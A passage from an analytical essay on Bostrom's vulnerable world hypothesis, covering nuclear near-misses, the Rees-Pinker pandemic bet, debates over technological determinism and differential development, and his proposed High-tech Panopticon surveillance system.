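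AI could also protect people against other vulnerabilities. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help counter new biological weapons, advise governments on the consequences of their decisions, and help them avoid war. It might reduce the risk from several types of vulnerability at once, which few other inventions could do.

Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise tensions enough to cause a major war, before anyone had an AI system that could prevent either. Better medicines would take longer to help, because they need clinical trials and large-scale production. He therefore thinks any sharp change in the world's death rate around that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall, and he takes this as a reason to keep any pause short.

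The same danger could justify more delay at an earlier stage. Better disease monitoring, air filtration and stockpiles of protective equipment do not require superintelligence, and each extra year before dangerous models spread would let governments build more of these defenses. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how people use the time and whether dangerous models are already in circulation when it begins.

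## How likely is it that the hypothesis is true?

Nobody has given a well-supported probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Bostrom doesn't offer one. He only thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, partly because it is true if people develop even one set of capabilities that would almost certainly devastate civilization in the default condition. To rule it out, someone would have to be sure that no future inventions will provide such capabilities.

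But the same reasoning favours any claim that something will happen "at some point". It is just as hard to rule out that someone will one day invent a cheap device that makes mass killing impossible. Concluding more than that the question is open therefore requires evidence about how dangerous technology has been and how that is changing.

### Have we been lucky?

Bostrom's clearest example of humanity having "just been lucky" is that atomic bombs turned out to be hard to make. A calculation by Nielsen suggests that humanity's escape was narrower than this implies, because the cost of energy does little to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices, and the American B83 hydrogen bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. Nielsen also quotes the bomb designer Ted Taylor,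 who thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium.

The lack of accidents with common materials is limited comfort because, as Nielsen points out, a scientist who understands a material can deliberately search for arrangements that chance would never produce. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, they could start one that burned through the sand and spread across the planet. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, so the example shows how a danger could stay hidden but not how common such dangers are.

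Another kind of luck may explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war. The two superpowers' arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom cites lists of accidents and crises, including the explosion of an American Titan II missile, which did not set off its warhead. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorize Soviet nuclear strikes.

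President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The two estimates are compatible, because if the Cuban crisis carried a one-in-three risk, the rest of the Cold War would need to add only a one-in-four risk to bring the chance of peace down to half. An even chance of war, spread evenly over the 42 years between the first Soviet nuclear test and 1991, comes to about 1.6 per cent a year.

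Both figures are based on judgment. Kennedy was guessing what Soviet leaders would have done, and he didn't know that their forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Lundgren had to judge how close each incident came to war, and a false alarm that an officer correctly dismissed can count as a narrow escape or as a safeguard that worked. Two prominent scholars of international security, Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, have argued that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

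The long peace gives Waltz and Mueller limited support. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 44 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower. That person should now give the higher risk a probability of about 32 per cent, down from 50.

A nuclear war in the early 1960s would probably have met Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Ellsberg, who had worked on American war plans, later reported that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their own attack to kill about 600 million people, almost a fifth of humanity. If Kennedy and Lundgren were roughly right, states ran about an even risk of devastation with a technology whose dangers they understood. This is a good reason to doubt that the present world order would cope with a worse technology.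 But an even risk is not "extremely likely", and it is not evidence about whether a worse technology exists.

### Survival as evidence

Humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because only survivors can observe it, as with the Earth's survival in the debate over collider safety. How much weaker depends on how many people the disaster would have killed.

Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a dangerous world would have had a 90 per cent chance of disaster by now. If the disaster could not have reduced the number of observers, the fact that none has happened should lower the probability that the world is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The table includes only people who would be alive to observe whether a disaster had happened.

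| Share of people the disaster would kill | Probability that the world is dangerous, after seeing no disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% |

Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. If it is, it greatly affects the existential-risk version of the hypothesis but barely affects the ordinary one. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold, would leave most people alive to remember it, so the absence of any such disaster is evidence against the ordinary version.

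But it is evidence about inventions that people have already made. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what it implies for later ones. If people have drawn N balls, none of them black, and every possible proportion of black balls seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next M balls include at least one black ball is

M/(N + M + 1)

The chance is about 9 per cent if people go on to make a tenth as many inventions as they have made so far, about 50 per cent if they make as many again, and 91 per cent if they make ten times as many.

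These numbers depend almost entirely on the starting assumption, which assigns zero probability to the urn containing no black balls. Someone who began by giving that possibility a 50 per cent chance, and then saw a million harmless inventions, should now favour it by about a million to one. Both calculations also assume that future inventions will resemble past ones. If technology is becoming more powerful, neither is reliable, and it is more useful to look at whether destruction is getting easier.

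### Is destruction getting easier?

Bostrom doesn't claim that large-scale harm is becoming easier to cause, but many people in the technology industry did when his paper appeared. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes.

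Overcoming Bias also quotes Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who looked at an index by the military historian Trevor Dupuy that estimates how many people a weapon could kill in an hour under ideal conditions. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

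Some of the worst attacks of this century fit Kelly's claim fairly well. In 2003 a man set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. The Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 others. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, or a little over 150 each. Modern attackers have gained more from crowded trains and tall buildings than from better weapons, since a lone arsonist in 1800 could already have burned down a crowded theatre.

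The record for biological weapons is also reassuring so far. When Pinker accepted Rees's bet, he listed the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 poisoning of 751 people in Oregon, which killed nobody, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five. A leak from a Soviet anthrax weapons plant killed 66.

But yearly deaths can stay flat until someone invents something new. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from the record of bombings before 1945. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, then the most senior American military officer and a former physics teacher, called the atomic bomb a foolish project that would never go off.

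Evidence of what people *could* do is more worrying, though it mostly concerns skilled teams. The first draft of the human genome was part of a $3 billion project, and sequencing a genome now costs less than $1,000. In 2011 two research groups made a dangerous strain of bird flu spread more easily. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made the extinct horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which implied that someone could make smallpox too. The trial of AI help for beginners suggests that untrained people remain far behind these teams.

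Hanson's objection therefore works well against the claim that individuals are already becoming deadlier. It is less effective against the hypothesis, which would be true if the danger arrived all at once. But without a trend, much of the case for a Type-1 vulnerability depends on thought experiments.

Catherine Brewer made a similar point in an August 2022 essay, one of several replies to Bostrom listed in the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. She thinks terrible acts look fairly easy to carry out and some people want to commit them, yet they keep not happening. Her possible explanations are that the acts are harder than they look, that the people who want to commit them are less competent than one might fear, or that existing precautions work better than they seem to. She accepts that a few decades is a short time to judge a risk that may last for centuries. The last explanation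 is especially important because, if it is right, ordinary precautions might also be enough in future.

### The bet on a million casualties

Rees first wrote about these dangers in 2002. He wagered that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. He expected thousands or even millions of people to have the skills by then, and thought governments would enforce rules on them about as well as they enforce drug laws. In 2017 Pinker took the other side of the bet, with $400 going to charity.

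Rees and Pinker set out their disagreement in *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He said that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that people tend to think pessimists serious and optimists naive, which distorts their estimates of the odds. Rees answered that one rare disaster can wipe out many years of gradual gains, and that the worst possible disasters have grown larger.

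Then Covid-19 passed the million mark easily. The bet's terms excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people. Rees and Pinker agreed to wait anyway, because they couldn't dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet using a question on the forecasting website Metaculus (2020), which asked whether at least two public health agencies would judge a laboratory origin of COVID-19 more likely than not before 2025. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, said that none of the 11 agencies on the list was likely to make that judgement. The question resolved to "No" and Pinker won, but he wrote in *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, that his victory did not settle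 the science (Pinker, 2024). He had already told Ridley that he would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also leaned towards a leak by the time the bet ended, so both men favoured the explanation that would have made Rees the winner.

The evidence has not become much clearer since. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence and based on new analysis rather than new information. The agency still considered both explanations plausible. That June, the WHO (2025) kept every hypothesis open because China and others had not shared enough information. Global News (2025) reported that the WHO's expert panel also said the available evidence supported a jump from animals.

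If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, Rees was right about error, and laboratory accidents are far more dangerous than the earlier record suggested. But the pandemic fell far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. One widely used estimate puts excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million, or 0.2 per cent of humanity, so the pandemic would have had to be roughly eighty times deadlier to reach that threshold. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the next year. We would also learn little from a laboratory accident about how many people would cause such a disaster deliberately.

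### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

Rees and Pinker had trouble deciding who had won their bet, even though it had a deadline and a numerical threshold and both men meant to be fair. The vulnerable world hypothesis has no deadline. Critics say that, given unlimited time, people might try almost everything that nature allows, so the hypothesis would amount to little more than the claim that a devastating technology is possible.

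Disaster is certain over unlimited time only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A steady risk of 10 per cent a century would eventually make disaster almost certain. But if the risk is 10 per cent in this century and halves in each century after that, the total risk is only about 19 per cent, however long people wait. Someone who expects defences and institutions to keep improving can therefore reject the hypothesis without denying that dangerous inventions are possible. It would help if people debating the hypothesis named a period, such as the next hundred years.

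The phrase "sufficiently exits" makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. If civilization lasts another thousand years, a believer can say that it must have left the default condition, or that it has not yet reached the dangerous capability.

The best reply is to say in advance what would count as an exit. For example, if millions of people became able to make engineered pathogens, and vaccines and clean indoor air kept deaths low while states gained no new power over their citizens, the hypothesis would clearly have failed in the field where it looks strongest. If only constant monitoring of every laboratory and home prevented disaster, it would have succeeded. People could still argue about cases in between, but they could no longer explain every outcome in the same way.

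### Defences in the same urn

Maxwell Tabarrok objected to the urn image in a July 2022 essay, arguing that a ball's colour isn't fixed because one invention can make another safe. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment would protect people from many pathogens, and even easily made nuclear bombs would be less dangerous if people lived in stronger buildings and much further apart. He thinks almost every black ball could probably be made safe by at least one other invention.

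If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the antidote first. With ten such pairs, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball is 1 in 1,024. Drawing several balls at once improves the odds, because a danger and its antidote may come out together. Tabarrok therefore favours faster invention on many fronts, which makes sense only if people can't reliably identify dangerous research and avoid it.

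A commenter on the essay replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as using it. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders must protect people everywhere. Tabarrok answered that he means an antidote cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both arrive together. This answers the objection but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. He admits that he can't disprove the belief that some technology is incompatible with civilization whatever else people invent.

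His objection is stronger against Bostrom's urn metaphor than against the hypothesis, because Bostrom already allows for vulnerabilities that close when protection arrives. The risk depends on how long the gap before protection lasts and how dangerous each year of it is. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of devastation, a five-year gap carries a risk of about 10 per cent and a fifty-year gap about 64 per cent. With a 50 per cent yearly chance, a five-year gap carries a risk of 97 per cent.

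Tabarrok writes in the tradition of the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that problems can be solved with enough knowledge and that nobody can predict what knowledge people will create. That unpredictability weakens Rees's confident odds and Tabarrok's confidence in antidotes equally.

Nielsen is more worried. For most of his life he assumed that the world was friendly and that people should pursue basic science aggressively, restricting only harmful applications. He now doubts that they should do so forever, although he gives no probability that the hypothesis is true. He suspects that people's views depend a good deal on their training. Physicists and biologists have often seen simple rules produce astonishing results, such as a nuclear chain reaction, and economists mostly have not. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, which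 he thinks may make catastrophic weapons easier to build by speeding up discovery.

### What would change the odds?

Another decade without nuclear war would change estimates of its probability very little. Someone who now thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent would still give the higher figure a 48 per cent chance after that decade.

A cheap way of producing plutonium or enriched uranium would change these estimates a lot, because it would remove most of what stops individuals and private groups from getting nuclear weapons. The estimates would also change a lot if small groups started to succeed at the kind of work Aum Shinrikyo failed at. Researchers could watch for this by recording failed attempts as well as deaths, which would also give Hanson something closer to the data series he asked for. Further discoveries like mirror life would matter most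 if scientists noticed the danger only after building the thing.

The likelihood of the hypothesis also depends on how quickly defences can be developed. Scientists had Covid-19 vaccines within a year but have not produced an HIV vaccine after forty years of work. Protection against many unknown pathogens at once would lower the probability of a biological black ball more than any single new drug.

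The most reassuring evidence would be many people having a dangerous capability and not using it. If a million people could make a devastating pathogen and none did so in twenty years, the yearly chance per person would very probably be below one in six million. Nobody would deliberately give that many people the capability as a test, but it may spread that widely anyway as technology gets cheaper.

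Some evidence for the hypothesis may never be published, because experts who find it have reason to keep it secret. Nielsen admits that proving that a cheap and catastrophic recipe exists is a fascinating puzzle for a scientist, but he thinks scientists should resist it. Taylor refused to describe the simplest bomb he could think of. If other experts have found such recipes and also kept them secret, the published evidence makes the world look safer than it is.

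## Does the argument assume that technology cannot be steered?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which suggests that people can't see what they will get. Critics reply that this describes research poorly, because people choose what to fund and often know what they are looking for. The United States had an atomic bomb by 1945 because its government spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people to build one. An account of technology that leaves out such decisions also leaves out the most obvious place to prevent a disaster, which makes policing and world government look more necessary than they are.

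Ćirković finds the same gap in the definition of the semi-anarchic default condition. In his view, limited policing, limited governance and mixed motives matter only once a dangerous technology has appeared. He argues that invention is itself semi-anarchic and that it makes more sense to control it at the source than to police the results. He overstates the first point a little, because stronger global governance could also stop states from developing a weapon. But he is right that "technological development continues" is ambiguous. It could describe a world that invents whatever it can, or one that keeps inventing but avoids certain fields.

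Bostrom's earlier work gives the critics more to object to. He proposed the "technological completion conjecture" in a 2009 essay on the future of humanity. It holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He accepted that the conjecture could be false. Some capabilities might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might keep inventing but never develop them, which is what anyone who thinks technology can be steered hopes for.

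In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make determinism one of their main complaints about research on existential risk. They argue that leading writers, including Bostrom, often treat dangers as the product of inevitable and almost autonomous progress, and so rarely examine the political and economic forces behind it. Cremer and Kemp can't tell whether this determinism is a prediction or a preference. They suspect a preference, because scholars who will not consider halting AI research are often willing to restrict risky experiments on pathogens, and advanced AI, unlike those experiments, is central to the future that many of these scholars hope for.

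The belief that technology cannot be steered may also suit people with power. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, two of the university's researchers argue that choices about technology shape the future, and that it is convenient for those who control these choices to make the outcome look predetermined. A company that says its product is inevitable doesn't have to explain why it is building it. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, though they may still be true.

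### What determinism can mean

The political scientist Allan Dafoe complained in 2015 that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a label for views they want to dismiss. He used the term for claims that emphasize how far technology develops on its own, or how strongly it shapes society. Someone can believe that technology strongly shapes society without believing that it develops on its own. For example, the printing press may have transformed Europe even though its inventor could easily have failed.

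Dafoe also argued that the answer depends on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies a single invention finds accidents, quarrels and choices, but over thousands of years the pattern looks much more regular. For example, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently.

He explained this regularity by military and economic competition. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he recalled the saying that technology only opens a door, and added that competition "forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology until one of them gains an advantage from it. The others must then adopt it or lose resources to that group. Japan roughly illustrates this. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, it was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, and its gun-making declined for two centuries, though historians dispute how far. After American warships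 arrived in 1853, it hurried to acquire modern weapons.

Cremer and Kemp call this view more sophisticated than plain determinism but still doubt it. They point out that people used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could use it in towns full of people desperate for work. The second example partly supports Dafoe, since steam gave factory owners cheaper labour and so a commercial advantage.

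The vulnerable world hypothesis depends on only one of the claims that people call determinism:

| Claim | Does the hypothesis depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Technology determines how societies organize themselves | No. Bostrom thinks people could change the world order in time |
| Nobody can influence when inventions arrive, or in what order | No |
| People will eventually develop every important capability that is possible | No, though it would help |
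| People who keep inventing in the default condition will at some point develop at least one devastating capability | Yes |

The last claim is much weaker than the completion conjecture. Suppose 20 possible technologies would each devastate civilization, and each has a 10 per cent chance of ever being developed. If these chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that people develop at least one. They probably aren't independent, because a world that was good at avoiding one dangerous technology would probably be good at avoiding others. If a single cause, such as strong scientific norms, kept people from developing any of the 20, the total risk could stay near 10 per cent.

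The hypothesis also allows for some kinds of steering. A worldwide ban that reliably stopped every state and laboratory would require so much policing and governance that the world would have left the default condition. Bostrom allows for that exit, so such a ban would not count against his hypothesis. The objection is strongest if ordinary means, such as research budgets, national laws and scientists' own standards, could permanently keep people away from devastating technologies.

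### Feeling for the black balls

Bostrom admits that his original urn metaphor leaves no room for steering, and he offers a modified version. The texture of the balls is correlated with their colour, so people get some warning before they take a ball out. Elastic bands join some of the balls, so pulling out one drags others along. The urn is shaped like a tube, because some technologies must come before others. A crowd of prospectors, rather than one careful hand, reaches in for "gold and glory, and citations".

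Suppose, for illustration, that one ball in a thousand is black, and that 90 per cent of black balls and 5 per cent of the others feel rough. People who draw 1,000 balls without checking their texture have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one black ball. If they draw 1,000 smooth balls instead, the chance falls to 10 per cent, but it rises to 65 per cent after 10,000 smooth balls. An imperfect warning therefore delays the danger without removing it.

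The risk is higher when many people are drawing, because some may ignore texture. If a fifth of the draws came from such people, the chance of a black ball in 1,000 draws would be about 25 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the rough balls are black, so a scientist who ignores a warning will usually turn out to have been right, which makes warnings hard to enforce.

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argues that this makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of invention still matters. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus is far more useful than one that arrives ten years after it. Delay is also useful in itself if civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions. Even if devastation were unavoidable, many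 people would prefer it to happen after they and their families had died.

Bostrom also answers the common excuse that "if I don't develop it, somebody else will". If a scientist's work makes no difference to when a discovery happens, it wastes time and money, and the scientist should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, it could matter a great deal. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 per cent chance each month of killing 1.2 billion people until a defence is ready. Delaying the weapon by one month would save 12 million lives on average, as long as work on the defence did not slow down too.

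Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could reliably rank the dangers of technologies that don't exist yet. They also doubt that fine-tuning the speed of many connected technologies worldwide would be easier than banning some. The first objection is serious. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma behind it. A technology is easy to change early on, but its effects are hard to foresee then, and by the time people can see them, the technology is hard to change. Bostrom cites him and concedes that differential development is difficult to get right.

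The second objection is weaker, because a ban is one way of slowing a technology. Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom considers it unrealistic and extremely costly to discontinue certain developments. In his 2019 article, those words apply to stopping *all* technological development, and he adds that it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research. He and his critics disagree about how much such limits could achieve, but they disagree less than they appear to about whether to try them.

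### Laser enrichment

Bostrom's main example of research to avoid is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs uranium with about 90 per cent. Most plants enrich uranium in long chains of centrifuges. Laser separation instead uses light tuned to affect only the atoms or molecules containing uranium-235, which makes them easier to separate. A process that used less energy or fitted into a smaller building would be easier to hide. Enrichment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so consumers would save little. Bostrom thinks the world would be better off if enriching uranium somehow became harder.

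Laser enrichment of uranium has developed slowly, mostly for commercial reasons. An American company gave up one laser method in 1999 after the government spent many years and well over a billion dollars on it. But another company, Global Laser Enrichment, kept working on a different method and in 2025 applied for a licence to build a plant in Kentucky. By then the United States had banned imports of Russian enriched uranium because of the war in Ukraine and badly wanted suppliers of its own.

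Dafoe's account of competition would predict something close to this. The danger was well known, and American physicists had asked regulators to consider it, but the work continued because it offered a strategic advantage. The slow progress still gave inspectors and intelligence agencies decades to improve their methods for finding secret plants. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they used that time well.

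### The cost of stopping

Bostrom rejects a complete halt to invention partly because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that this judgement depends on a particular idea of a good future, in which humanity must reach very advanced technology to fulfil its potential. Many people would not see a peaceful world with today's technology as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also see no reason why humanity could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes while leaving other dangerous fields alone.

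The comparison is also uneven, because Bostrom measures devastation by deaths and lost output but condemns stagnation for the future it would rule out. A halt to invention might not count as devastation by his test, since world output could stay level and nobody would have to die. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive could reasonably fear a black ball much more than stagnation.

Concern for the living can also count against delay. In a note comparing natural and technological dangers, Bostrom describes the "bleeding world hypothesis", that the world is losing value at a substantial rate while people wait. The most familiar reason is that people are dying of old age who might live much longer with better technology. Much present suffering might also be avoidable, and a natural disaster could end civilization before it achieved much. He adds two more exotic possibilities, that unknown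 physics might let people create happy new universes and that superintelligent beings elsewhere might be growing impatient for humanity to advance.

Ageing is the easiest case to quantify. About 60 million people die each year, perhaps 40 million of them from diseases of old age. If stopping research for a year delayed a cure for ageing by a year, about 40 million more people would die. To save lives overall, the stop would have to reduce the chance of a disaster killing 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, by more than 3 percentage points. For a disaster that killed everyone, a reduction of half a percentage point would be enough.

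These figures give every death equal weight, although a disaster would kill many young people who had more years left. They also depend on a cure for ageing being possible. Even so, they are a good argument against stopping all research, but a poor one against avoiding a few dangerous fields, because giving up laser enrichment, for example, would do little to delay medicine.

### Can people forget how to make something?

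Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had already questioned this idea in 1995, after interviewing nuclear weapons designers. They argued that designing a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, the judgement and skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. If states stopped designing these weapons and the last experienced designers retired without training successors, some of this knowledge would disappear, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

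Part of their evidence was the slow progress of countries that already had good information. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but it took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in 1947. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies, but did not test a bomb until 1949. Tacit knowledge may not account for all of these delays, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

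A clearer case came in the 2000s, when the United States wanted to refurbish warheads containing a secret material, code-named Fogbank, which it had last made around 1989. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually managed to make Fogbank again, after delays and tens of millions of dollars in extra costs. They found that the process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original makers had not understood.

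People can lose a technology, and Bostrom allows that technological regress can close a vulnerability. But American engineers relearned how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, within a few years because they knew it was possible and had samples to study. Forgetting would also be too slow to help in an emergency, since experts would first have to stop working and then grow old.

More importantly, the need for tacit knowledge gives the least protection against the inventions that worry Bostrom most. Type-1 technologies are by definition easy to use. A pathogen that took decades of laboratory experience to make would not be one, because five semi-skilled people could not make it. The need for experience may explain why biological attacks have been rare, but it may decrease as people turn skills into machines, kits and videos. A video can show what written instructions leave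 out, which may be why the beginners in the trial of AI help rated YouTube so highly.

### A map of future inventions

Ćirković proposes that researchers chart possible technologies before anyone invents them, in a map like the "tech tree" in strategy games, which shows which inventions each new one requires. Analysts could then mark the dangerous branches so that people could avoid them. He compares this to car repair. A car's thousands of parts baffle its owner, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

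He thinks technology can be mapped in a way that art cannot, because even a brilliant inventor has to develop, test and improve a device in steps that build on existing technology. Engineers already forecast developments in fields such as mining, aerospace and cloud computing. For more distant possibilities he points to "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics would allow people to build. Such a map can show where the dangers are without predicting where people will go, so it need not be deterministic.

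Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by pointing out that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. But these examples cannot show that any particular project will work. The car comparison also makes the task look easier than it is, because mechanics learn from thousands of cars that have already broken down, while nobody has experience of repairing future technology.

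The atomic bomb is a fair test of whether people can foresee a dangerous technology early enough to steer away from it. In 1930 physicists had not yet discovered the neutron or uranium fission, so no one could have worked out how to build a bomb from known physics. Someone might still have identified atomic weapons as a possibility, since H. G. Wells had imagined them in 1914. By 1939 experts could have predicted the steps to a bomb quite accurately, but the first one was only six years away.

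A map detailed enough to show scientists exactly what to avoid would also show a terrorist exactly where to look. Bostrom calls this an information hazard and notes that risk assessment can increase a risk for this reason. Ćirković does not discuss this hazard. Keeping the map secret would only partly help, because the many researchers who need to avoid the danger would not know where it was. Szilard faces the same dilemma in the easy nukes story.

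In 2011 and 2012, scientists argued over whether to publish results on how bird flu could spread more easily, and the argument may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom concludes that scientific self-censorship mostly seems half-hearted and ineffective, though he notes that successful cases might never become public.

A rough map of dangerous technologies is less risky than a detailed one. The warning "Don't build mirror bacteria" gives no method, and the work is hard enough that the warning helps an attacker very little. Such a warning is safe when turning the idea into a weapon is long and difficult work. In the easy nukes story, a single hint would be enough for a clever student, so even a rough map would be dangerous. Mapping is therefore most useful for technologies that are still far off, and it could help funding bodies decide which defences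 to fund well before anyone needs them.

### Technologies that people gave up

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather warfare. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of environmental modification, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed research. But the convention still allows peaceful uses, and China now runs a very large cloud-seeding programme. It was also unclear whether the weapon worked well, so governments gave up little by renouncing it.

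Human cloning is a stronger case. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and in 2018 a Chinese team reported cloning monkeys by a similar method. Many countries have banned the cloning of people, and no one is known to have produced a cloned child. This restraint has lasted nearly thirty years without a world government or any surveillance of fertility clinics.

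Human cloning is also a technology that almost nobody needs. It gives a country no military advantage and a company very little profit, and most people find the idea repellent. Dafoe's mechanism would therefore predict restraint with cloning, and much less with laser enrichment or advanced AI. The mechanism may offer some hope about pathogens, since a plague that cannot be aimed is of little use to most governments. But the knowledge needed to make one is tied to medicine, the kind of link Bostrom pictures as an elastic band between balls.

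Scientists had a similar understanding that no one should edit the genes of human embryos to make babies. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, and three children were eventually born from his experiments. A Chinese court sent him to prison, other scientists condemned him, and no confirmed case has followed. A single violation in several years is a considerable success for a rule on gene editing, but if the rule covered a pathogen that could kill billions, one violation would be a disaster unless the years before it had been enough to prepare a defence.

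## Would mass surveillance make the world safe?

The rule against editing embryos works because most scientists obey it and a court punished one who broke it. But a Type-1 vulnerability could be fatal to civilization even if the police caught every offender after the attack. Bostrom therefore argues for preventive policing strong enough to stop attackers while they are still preparing.

### Why punishment is not enough

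The threat of prison deters people who want to stay free. Someone who plans to extort money by threatening a city has to survive to spend it, so a high chance of getting caught might well deter him. That risk would not stop someone who expected to die in the attack, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to get caught.

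In the "easy nukes" scenario, secrecy and controls on materials fail, and asking researchers to be more careful does not stop someone who means harm. The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

Whether police could use mass surveillance to stop an attack depends on how long the preparation takes, how much of it they could see, and whether it looks different from things people should be free to do. Growing a pathogen might take weeks and need distinctive equipment, but making Bostrom's hypothetical nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery might take a minute and look like mending a torch. Bostrom thinks it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities, and he expects better technology to increase that share.

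### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with an imaginary system called the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmates knowing when he was looking.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI programs work out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

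The officer can use the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few people who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Because the cameras can record screens and keyboards, encrypting messages would give little protection.

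Bostrom's system includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name badges until an investigation needs them. AI programs and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. In another version, the system sends an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alerts the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

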